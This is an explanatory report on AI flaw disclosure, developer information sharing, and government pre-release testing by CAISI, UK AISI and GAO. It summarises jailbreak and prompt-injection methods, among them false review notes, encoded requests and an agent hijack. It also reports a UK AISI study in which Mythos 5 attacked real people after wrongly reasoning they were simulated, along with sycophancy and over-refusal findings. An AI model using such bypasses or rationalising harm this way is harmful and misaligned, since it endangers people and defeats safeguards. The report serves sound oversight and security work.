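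Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* why this 30-year-old practice fits AI badly. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one message is almost useless. Even thousands of missed messages may only lead to a small addition to the training data. But an easy method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting, and some other failures are unacceptable even once.

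A developer can therefore reject a sound report by claiming that the failure falls within the model's normal error rate, and outsiders may be unable to check. A researcher can also make a good system look bad by picking out its worst answers.

Fixing a flaw in a model may require the developer to retrain it, change its design or narrow its purpose, rather than issue a patch. Most commercial models run on the developer's computers, and users often can't tell which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, outsiders can't reproduce the original failure. Cattell and colleagues could point to only two CVE entries for machine learning systems, apart from flaws in supporting software. When researchers found a way to fool Cylance's malware detector, the CERT coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University published a note on the flaw, but it never got a CVE number.

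A single flaw can also affect many developers' models, and the finder usually has to contact each developer separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the finder had accessed it, which developers need to know before they can fix the flaw. Only two forms asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

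### Proposals for a common report

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the word "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would state that purpose and those limits in an extended model card, a document that describes a model and its uses. An automated check would rerun each reported failure, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

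A developer could protect itself under this definition by describing the model's purpose very narrowly. The proposal therefore widens the scope to include common uses that the developer didn't foresee. The panel is harder to set up, because developers have little reason to accept its rulings while the scheme is voluntary. Cattell and colleagues announced a pilot but had no results when they wrote.

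Longpre and colleagues count anything that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit safety policy as a flaw, so a finder can report a harm even if the developer has no written rule against it. They draw on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, which they also cite for the criticism that reporting channels don't work together.

The FLARE-AI reporting tool was built after consultation with 49 experts at 32 organisations. It requires six answers and accepts up to 30. The first three questions are yes-or-no and cover whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person reporting it to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. For all other flaws, the tool produces a machine-readable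 report and, if the person wishes, sends it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

Majumdar and colleagues describe a disclosure centre that would route reports by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. This would help most when the person who finds a problem doesn't know who else it affects.

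Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, and security researchers have used prototypes to report flaws they already knew about. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. It should save people who report flaws a good deal of typing, but developers can still ignore the reports.

### From one company to another

The leading developers have their own private channel. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three categories:

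- flaws, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an ability to act without human control

The agreement is meant for large risks to national security and public safety, so a finding that a model gives worse advice to customers of one ethnic group would probably fall outside it. Before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

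The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of the information members receive, all limited to safety and security. They include improving safeguards, developing new tests and planning for incidents. For example, a firm could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to train its own model to refuse, but not to advertise against that rival.

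Only members may receive the information, and in May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models also failed in the hijacking contest, were not members. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes plans for a trial with other leading AI companies and for channels to governments where needed. The Forum was still working on both in May.

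Members have shared collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and the Forum says this has led to "concrete" improvements at their firms. It doesn't say how many flaws were shared or fixed, or describe a particular case, so outsiders can't judge how much good the agreement does.

The Frontier Model Forum keeps this exchange of findings separate from mandatory incident reporting, and stated in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it plays no part in such reports. A company sends those reports to an authority after an event that the law defines. Sharing is continuous, runs in both directions and can include near-misses that no law covers.

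### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each gave the other access through its developer API, with some filters relaxed. They exchanged results before publishing separate reports on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with two Claude models for comparison. In the largest test, an AI agent invented unusual situations and played them out with each model. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 judged the conversations and was also one of the models tested, though it could rarely tell which model's answers it was reading.

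GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, and usually a direct request was enough. The reasoning model o3 did at least as well as Anthropic's best models on most tests, although it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. The report's summary rates o4-mini at least as highly as Claude, which is too favourable, because the detailed results put it among the models that did worse on many measures.

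OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept to the system's instructions better than any other model tested when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

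On one jailbreak test, OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that the automated judge had caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. The judge handled blunt refusals well but often marked tactful redirections as failures, and Claude redirected more often. If OpenAI had published only the raw scores, its competitor would have looked more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the staff's review suggested.

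Each company had built its tests around its own models, which limits any comparison. Anthropic's software handled tools in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI took the prompts for one test from attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's models, so that test may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. Neither company claims to have made an exact comparison. The exercise is good evidence that particular failures exist, but it doesn't reliably show which company's models are safer.

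OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but Bowman and colleagues stress the "substantial logistical investment" and expect such exercises to remain a small part of their work. They think publishing test materials would reach more people for less effort. The findings also became outdated quickly, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Unrelated disputes like this can end a testing arrangement between rivals.

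### Between companies and government

The newest government channel in the United States handles flaws in software, not the behaviour of AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to stop several teams from scanning the same software, check that vulnerabilities are real, and coordinate patches. The order also sets up a separate voluntary scheme for government testing of models.

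AI has made the job more urgent because it finds software flaws faster than people can sort them. The clearinghouse is meant for flaws like the one Microsoft's red team found in the video program, not for weaknesses in how a model responds to text, such as the one exposed by the sentence hidden in the accountancy firm's invoice.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports of vulnerabilities. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials declined to name the participating companies. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't order companies to make them. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified who would run it day to day or how it would protect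 sensitive data.

CISA later explained that Gold Eagle screens reports, removes duplicates and opens cases in VINCE, the agency's main platform for coordinated disclosure, for those that qualify (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. CISA's wider role is less certain, as Geller (2026) reported on 5 October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was missing from the government's latest AI security project.

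The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to pass warnings about AI security threats between critical industries. That role is closer to what the accountancy firm needed. Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre, and Gold Eagle's stated task covers only part of what the plan described.

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. Longpre and colleagues found that CISA's incident form had at least 18 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's bug bounty form, and that few AI researchers knew about the agency's reporting channels. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points companies to state and private schemes as well as federal ones.

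### What holds sharing back

A published attack helps attackers as well as defenders. Whoever finds a flaw therefore usually gives the details to those who can fix it, and publishes only a general description until they have done so. This is long-established practice in software, and the Forum's members do something similar with jailbreaks. But a small developer outside the group gets no warning. Longpre and colleagues add that any central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so their tool doesn't keep the reports.

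Companies also worry that sharing information will trigger a duty to report. The EU's AI Act, for example, includes incident reporting for high-risk systems. If discussing near-misses created new legal duties, lawyers would advise staff to stay quiet. The Forum proposes that laws define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near-misses to voluntary channels. It has kept its own exchange separate from mandatory reporting, but a narrow definition would benefit the companies it represents, which would have to report. A fairer rule would make the duty depend on what happened, so that sharing a near-miss or a serious incident would not change whether a company had to report it.

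Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Companies that exchange plans for prices or release dates can break the law, because each can then adjust its plans to the other's. A warning about an unreleased model's dangerous abilities could easily reveal when the model is due. The Forum worked with its members' lawyers for about a year to define what members could share, which led to the limits on subjects and uses. By the Forum's own assessment, its system ensures compliance with competition law. Another difficulty is that the channel is open only to members, so six large companies get security warnings that their smaller competitors don't.

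Trade secrets are easier to protect, because a finder can describe an attack and the model version it worked on without explaining how the model was built. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise used only public models, and Anthropic had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. This kept the reasoning from a competitor but ruled out some of Anthropic's tests.

Researchers fear legal action for testing without permission, and some developers have been asked to adopt the safe harbour proposed as a remedy. A company may fear that a written warning to its rivals will be used as evidence that it knew about a flaw and released the product anyway. The Forum calls for clearer legal protection for responsible sharing. Its private agreement can limit what members do with one another's information, but it can't stop an injured customer from suing.

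### One flaw, four developers

The accountancy firm's assistant uses a model from a developer called Alder. Suppose the security tester who found the invoice attack discovers that it also works on models from three other developers, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, which all allow such tests. All four developers are fictional. Alder and Birch belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Cedar is a start-up and Dogwood publishes models that anyone can download, and neither is a member.

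| Day | Who tells whom | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester tells the accountancy firm and, with its consent, all four developers and a coordination centre | The steps, the versions, how often the attack works, and a plan to publish on day 90. Only the firm's own copy names the firm. |
| 3 | The centre tells each developer | Three other developers have the same flaw, and all four should keep to the same date. It keeps their replies private. |
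| 7 | Cedar tells the tester | It can't reproduce the attack. She finds that it tried a newer version and sends the right settings. |
| 10 | Alder, with the tester's consent, tells the Forum's other members | The technique and 30 variants, so that members she never tested can check their models |
| 10 | The centre tells Cedar and Dogwood | The same 30 variants, which they can't get through the Forum |
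| 14 | Birch tells CISA | An ordinary software bug that it found in its attachment reader while investigating. The model's behaviour is not part of this report. |
| 35 | Alder, Birch and Cedar tell the tester | Their fixes are ready. She tries new variants, and Birch's fix fails. |
| 50 | Birch tells the tester, and Dogwood tells the businesses it knows are running its model | Birch has a second fix, which passes her tests. Dogwood has a safer version and asks the businesses to switch. |
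| 60 | All four tell their business customers | What to change in their products, such as showing the recipient's address before a file goes out |
| 90 | The tester and the centre tell the public | The type of flaw, the affected versions and the fixes, but no working attack |

The tester withholds the working attack even on day 90 because Dogwood can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. With ordinary software, she might have published the attack so that users could check their own systems.

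These dates apply only if nobody else finds the flaw. If fraudsters start using it on day 20, the centre tells all four developers the same day, and they warn their customers without waiting for a complete fix. A developer that learns of a real theft also has to check whether the law requires it to report the theft, regardless of what it has already told the Forum. The October 2026 practices on notifying victims would apply if one of the developer's own agents had caused the harm during a test.

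The developers may still disagree about severity. Alder rates the flaw as moderate because its filters catch most attempts, while Dogwood rates it as high because many people run its model with no filters. Both could be right, since the damage depends on the system around the model. The centre therefore publishes both ratings with the reasons, so each customer can see which set-up is closer to its own.

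## Government testing of models under agreements with developers

The security tester in that example had only a customer's access to the four developers' models, which were already on sale. A government body that has an agreement with a developer can attack a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. CAISI does this work in the United States and UK AISI does it in Britain. Both rely on voluntary agreements, so developers can refuse.

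### What the agreements promise

CAISI signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intentions that usually has no legal force. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release. In return, it planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

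CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST didn't list the evaluations. Neither announcement gives a minimum testing time or describes what happens if the testers find something serious.

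### From first access to feedback

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both posted by the companies on 12 September 2025, give the fullest accounts of what developers hand over to government testers. The testers didn't get everything these posts describe in every test.

| What the developer supplies | Why testers want it |
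|---|---|
| Safeguards that are still in development | The developer can fix a weakness before any criminal meets it |
| Versions of the model with none, some or all of the safeguards | Testers can build an attack on the unprotected model and adapt it to each layer in turn |
| Internal rules on which requests are forbidden | Testers know exactly what counts as a success |
| The filters' scores or written reasoning | Testers can see how close an attempt came, or why a filter caught it |
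| An exemption from account bans | Testers can make many attempts without losing their access |

The scores save testers a lot of time. A tester who sees only that a filter blocked her message learns almost nothing. If the filter's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after she changes one sentence, she knows that the change helped and can build on it. Real attackers don't get the scores, so they may take much longer to find the same jailbreak.

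CAISI shares the testing with specialists from the rest of the government through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They develop tests and carry out joint red teaming on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

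The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, on premises and computers approved for state secrets. Private red teams can't easily match this, because judging whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct may take classified information. The model's developer may not be allowed to see that information either. Some of this work happens outside CAISI. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects nuclear misuse, and has deployed it.

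After the tests, the evaluators give feedback to the developer, which decides how to respond. The agreements provide for "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can't order a fix or stop a release.

The public may see a detailed report, a summary or nothing. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a technical report on their joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises the report by subject. The institutes did not have to publish it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

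### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. The team had learned how the system worked through early access, and then attacked the released version.

CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. At first they thought nobody could exploit the flaws because other parts of the product's design stood in the way, but they got past these protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. An attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

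This is good evidence for testing the whole system with a mixed team. Penetration testers working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and people testing only the model would not have looked for them.

The figures are less informative about how secure the product was afterwards. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50%, or say whether CAISI attacked again after the fix. One day is enough time to patch ordinary software but hardly enough to retrain a model, so the fix was probably in the software around the model, and the agent may have remained just as easy to hijack by other routes.

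### Three months on biological safeguards

From May to August 2025, UK AISI tried to find universal jailbreaks that would get OpenAI's systems to help with biological weapons. It tested the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and continued through the release of both. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code in some cases, corrected how it enforced its policies in others, and trained some classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks as a fixed test of its monitoring. Testing the finished product was especially useful because it exposed settings that let harmful material in or out unfiltered. Testing the filters one at a time could have missed these settings.

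According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably be detected and banned before finding one.

That inference is reasonable for an attacker with one account. But the testers were exempt from bans, so the exercise measured how many alarms they set off, not how far someone could get with a supply of new accounts. An attacker might also develop part of the method on a freely downloadable model, where nobody monitors use.

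### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic gave both governments several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the filters that it also tested by offering public prizes. Some of the testing took place before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The testers got past an early version by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material. Other attacks encoded harmful requests or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic says it patched the weakness to false notes and used the encoded attacks to improve detection. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal.

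One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to make a larger change. It encoded the conversation in a way that the filters couldn't detect, so Anthropic redesigned the architecture of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The accountancy firm responded this way only after its first filter had failed. Anthropic doesn't report how well the new design did against fresh attacks of the same class, and its post contains no counts or success rates.

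In Anthropic's experience, bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while a specialist team with deep access finds subtler flaws. The company stayed in daily contact with the government testers during critical phases, which it couldn't do with hundreds of bounty hunters.

### Who tells the story

Almost everything known about these results comes from the companies. On the day of the two posts, the AI Security Institute and NIST each published a short note that referred readers to the companies' websites for details. The companies therefore chose which findings to describe. Neither post mentions a finding that the company decided not to fix, or a release that it delayed because of the tests.

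Press coverage added little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* mostly retells the posts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers initially believed the ChatGPT Agent flaws were harmless, whereas OpenAI says CAISI believed this. This small discrepancy matters only because CAISI has not published its own account.

The companies' posts are still useful evidence that the flaws were real, because a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product and the government bodies endorsed both posts by pointing readers to them. The posts are much weaker evidence of how secure the products became.

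### Section 3 of the June 2026 order

The agreements with CAISI cover several kinds of danger. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, which also set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, added a separate arrangement that covers only cyberattacks. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it. NIST had only a consulting role, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

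The order describes the process as follows:

1. The government develops a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models and sets a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model that it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that does so becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's secrets, including against its own insiders.
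4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. That gives the government time to warn a bank or a power company before criminals can use it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 described as appropriate for most evaluations in the European code. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer only five.

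Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models to do well on its tasks, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold makes sense. If the government set the threshold too high, dangerous models would go unexamined and the public couldn't know.

The order bars the use of section 3 to create a licence or compulsory approval for new models. Even if the NSA found that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, it would have no power under this section to delay the model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a collection of sensitive details about leading models would attract attackers, and that the order provides no new funding.

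The government's other actions make the scheme look less voluntary. The same briefing refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In October 2026 the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A developer may volunteer a model partly because it expects harsher treatment if it refuses. But it may hold back if it fears that the results will lead to a ban. The briefing suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

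### A framework that outsiders couldn't read

A White House official said in early August that the framework was finished on time and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

The benchmark has to be secret to work, but the framework could describe in general terms how long tests last, what a company must supply and who sees the results, without helping anyone cheat. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposed ways to strengthen the order and objected to relying on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is needed.

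The headline of DiMolfetta (2026) is *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. "All" sounds broader than the order, which concerns models above a threshold, but it has some logic, since nobody can tell which side of the threshold a model falls on without testing it. Access to all models would also give the NSA, whose work includes breaking into foreign computers, an early look at the best hacking tools. The order's confidentiality terms protect developers, but nothing in section 3 addresses the agency's own interest in those tools.

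### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI struggled while the NSA's role grew. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), published on 8 November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Several other staff have left.

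CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. CAISI had earlier found that the Chinese model DeepSeek did worse than others on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* repeats a 12 October report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By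 November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these sources are anonymous, and neither report describes a formal change in who is in charge of CAISI.

Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies are also building their own evaluation teams or hiring outside ones.

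The 2025 results partly answer Koepke. Government testers could use secret knowledge and didn't depend on the developer for fees. But a company can turn them away, just as it can dismiss a private evaluator.

Those who welcome the move argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Others want a strong CAISI but don't say that the White House should run it. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called CAISI the right place for testing because of its expertise in measurement, which is an argument for leaving it at NIST. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. It also wants a single national safety regime, which would spare it from dealing with many state laws.

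The Associated Press found no case in which anyone had altered a finding. But CAISI no longer publishes, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone had. They also can't tell whether it stopped because of politics, secrecy or a shortage of staff. A shortage is plausible because testing agents takes a lot of work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even when they book a flight. Somebody has to examine every step, he said, because an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way.

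### UK AISI has more money and a less certain supply of models

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British body has roughly $80 million a year. UK AISI, which is part of the government's science and technology department, has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It continues to publish.

UK AISI's best-known result came on 1 December 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to work out for themselves how to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

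| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, about a third of the median time. UK AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could help the models do more.

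That is fair as a statement about the models, but it doesn't mean they could break into any well-defended company. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice the attack. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage they were supposed to complete first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into hardened organisations, but still advised organisations to review their risk assessments.

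The test shows how hard it is to keep up with new models. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that Henry de Zoete, the head of UK AISI, said the institute had expected to use this series of tests for much longer. According to the same report, OpenAI said UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and the company released the model two weeks before the results came out. The prime minister saw the findings before publication. Pre-release testing can therefore inform the developer and the government in time, even if customers see the results only after they have started using the product.

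UK AISI has also published research on an embarrassing incident in its own testing. After its agents attacked real people in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation to find out why Anthropic's model, Mythos 5, had attacked them. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

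Money doesn't guarantee access, however. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them, a British official confirmed in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated aim was to ensure the models were secure before American companies shared them abroad. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of its Mythos model without explanation. It declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

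The administration reversed its request in October, according to a newspaper report carried by The Straits Times. The December results suggest that OpenAI, at least, is cooperating again. But UK AISI's access to American models depends on the US government as well as the companies, and a voluntary agreement with a company cannot change that.

CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a much smaller budget than UK AISI's. Its output is harder to judge than UK AISI's, because some of the work is classified and only people inside the government and the companies can say how good the evaluations were.

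### Testing without an agreement

A government body can also test products without asking the developers. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, covertly tested the public versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users planning a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that all four products at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators bypassed the safeguards each time and had a plan from each product in under 12 hours. Outside experts judged the central parts of the plans workable.

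GAO needed nobody's permission and published its conclusions itself in November. It sensibly withheld the prompts. It also did not say which product had produced which plan.

GAO ran only one test on each product, and it agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to write the plans, so it is unclear how much the chatbots added beyond what a web search would have provided. Because they used ordinary accounts, they could show that the safeguards had failed but not which filter had missed what. UK AISI could give OpenAI that detail in 2025 because OpenAI had let it read the filters' reasoning.

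## How testing consortia are organised and what they produce

GAO, CAISI and UK AISI each tested particular products and reported what they found. Members of a testing consortium instead develop or run tests together, and they mostly produce sets of questions, definitions, software and advice on how to test. These shared methods are useful because success rates mean little when every team counts successes differently.

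The main American testing consortium is NIST's, in which companies, universities and civil society groups do research with the agency. The Frontier Model Forum instead passes findings between six companies, while TRAINS pools the expertise of government agencies. Microsoft set up EXTRA to widen its own red teaming.

### Three names in three years

The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), presents the consortium as part of the effort to create "safe and trustworthy" AI. NIST then received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*. In February 2024 the Commerce Secretary announced more than 200 members, which NIST called the largest collection of testing teams so far. Their planned work included guidelines for red teaming and capability evaluations.

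The first membership list, published by NIST (2024), includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, a healthcare company, several universities and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. This mix could help members choose what to test, since a bank knows more about fraud than most AI developers do. It also makes agreement harder, because a bank that buys models and a company that sells them want different things from a test.

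The members first met in person in December 2024 to review the year's progress and set priorities for 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Little public news followed until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited more organisations to join the about 280 that had taken part. The consortium's new focus was measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as part of the Trump administration's move away from "safety".

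Some of the earlier work survived the change in emphasis. For example, NIST restarted the group on chemical and biological security. The agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests they had slowed or stopped before then.

In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. By October the group had become the NIST SI Consortium, but its application page, updated on 20 October, still had "AI Consortium" in its title. Anyone looking for the group's work has to search under all three names.

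### What members sign

Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a US federal laboratory works with outside organisations. Under a CRADA, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay its partners. NIST may choose to offer a different agreement to an organisation that legally can't sign a CRADA.

An organisation applies to join by sending a letter that describes its expertise and what it would contribute. NIST asks members for knowledge of subjects such as security flaws, system design and psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities and traits). Members also contribute models, data, products, technical infrastructure or meeting space. NIST screens the applicants and selects from them first come, first served. This is simple to administer but doesn't ensure that small firms or people harmed by AI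 systems are represented.

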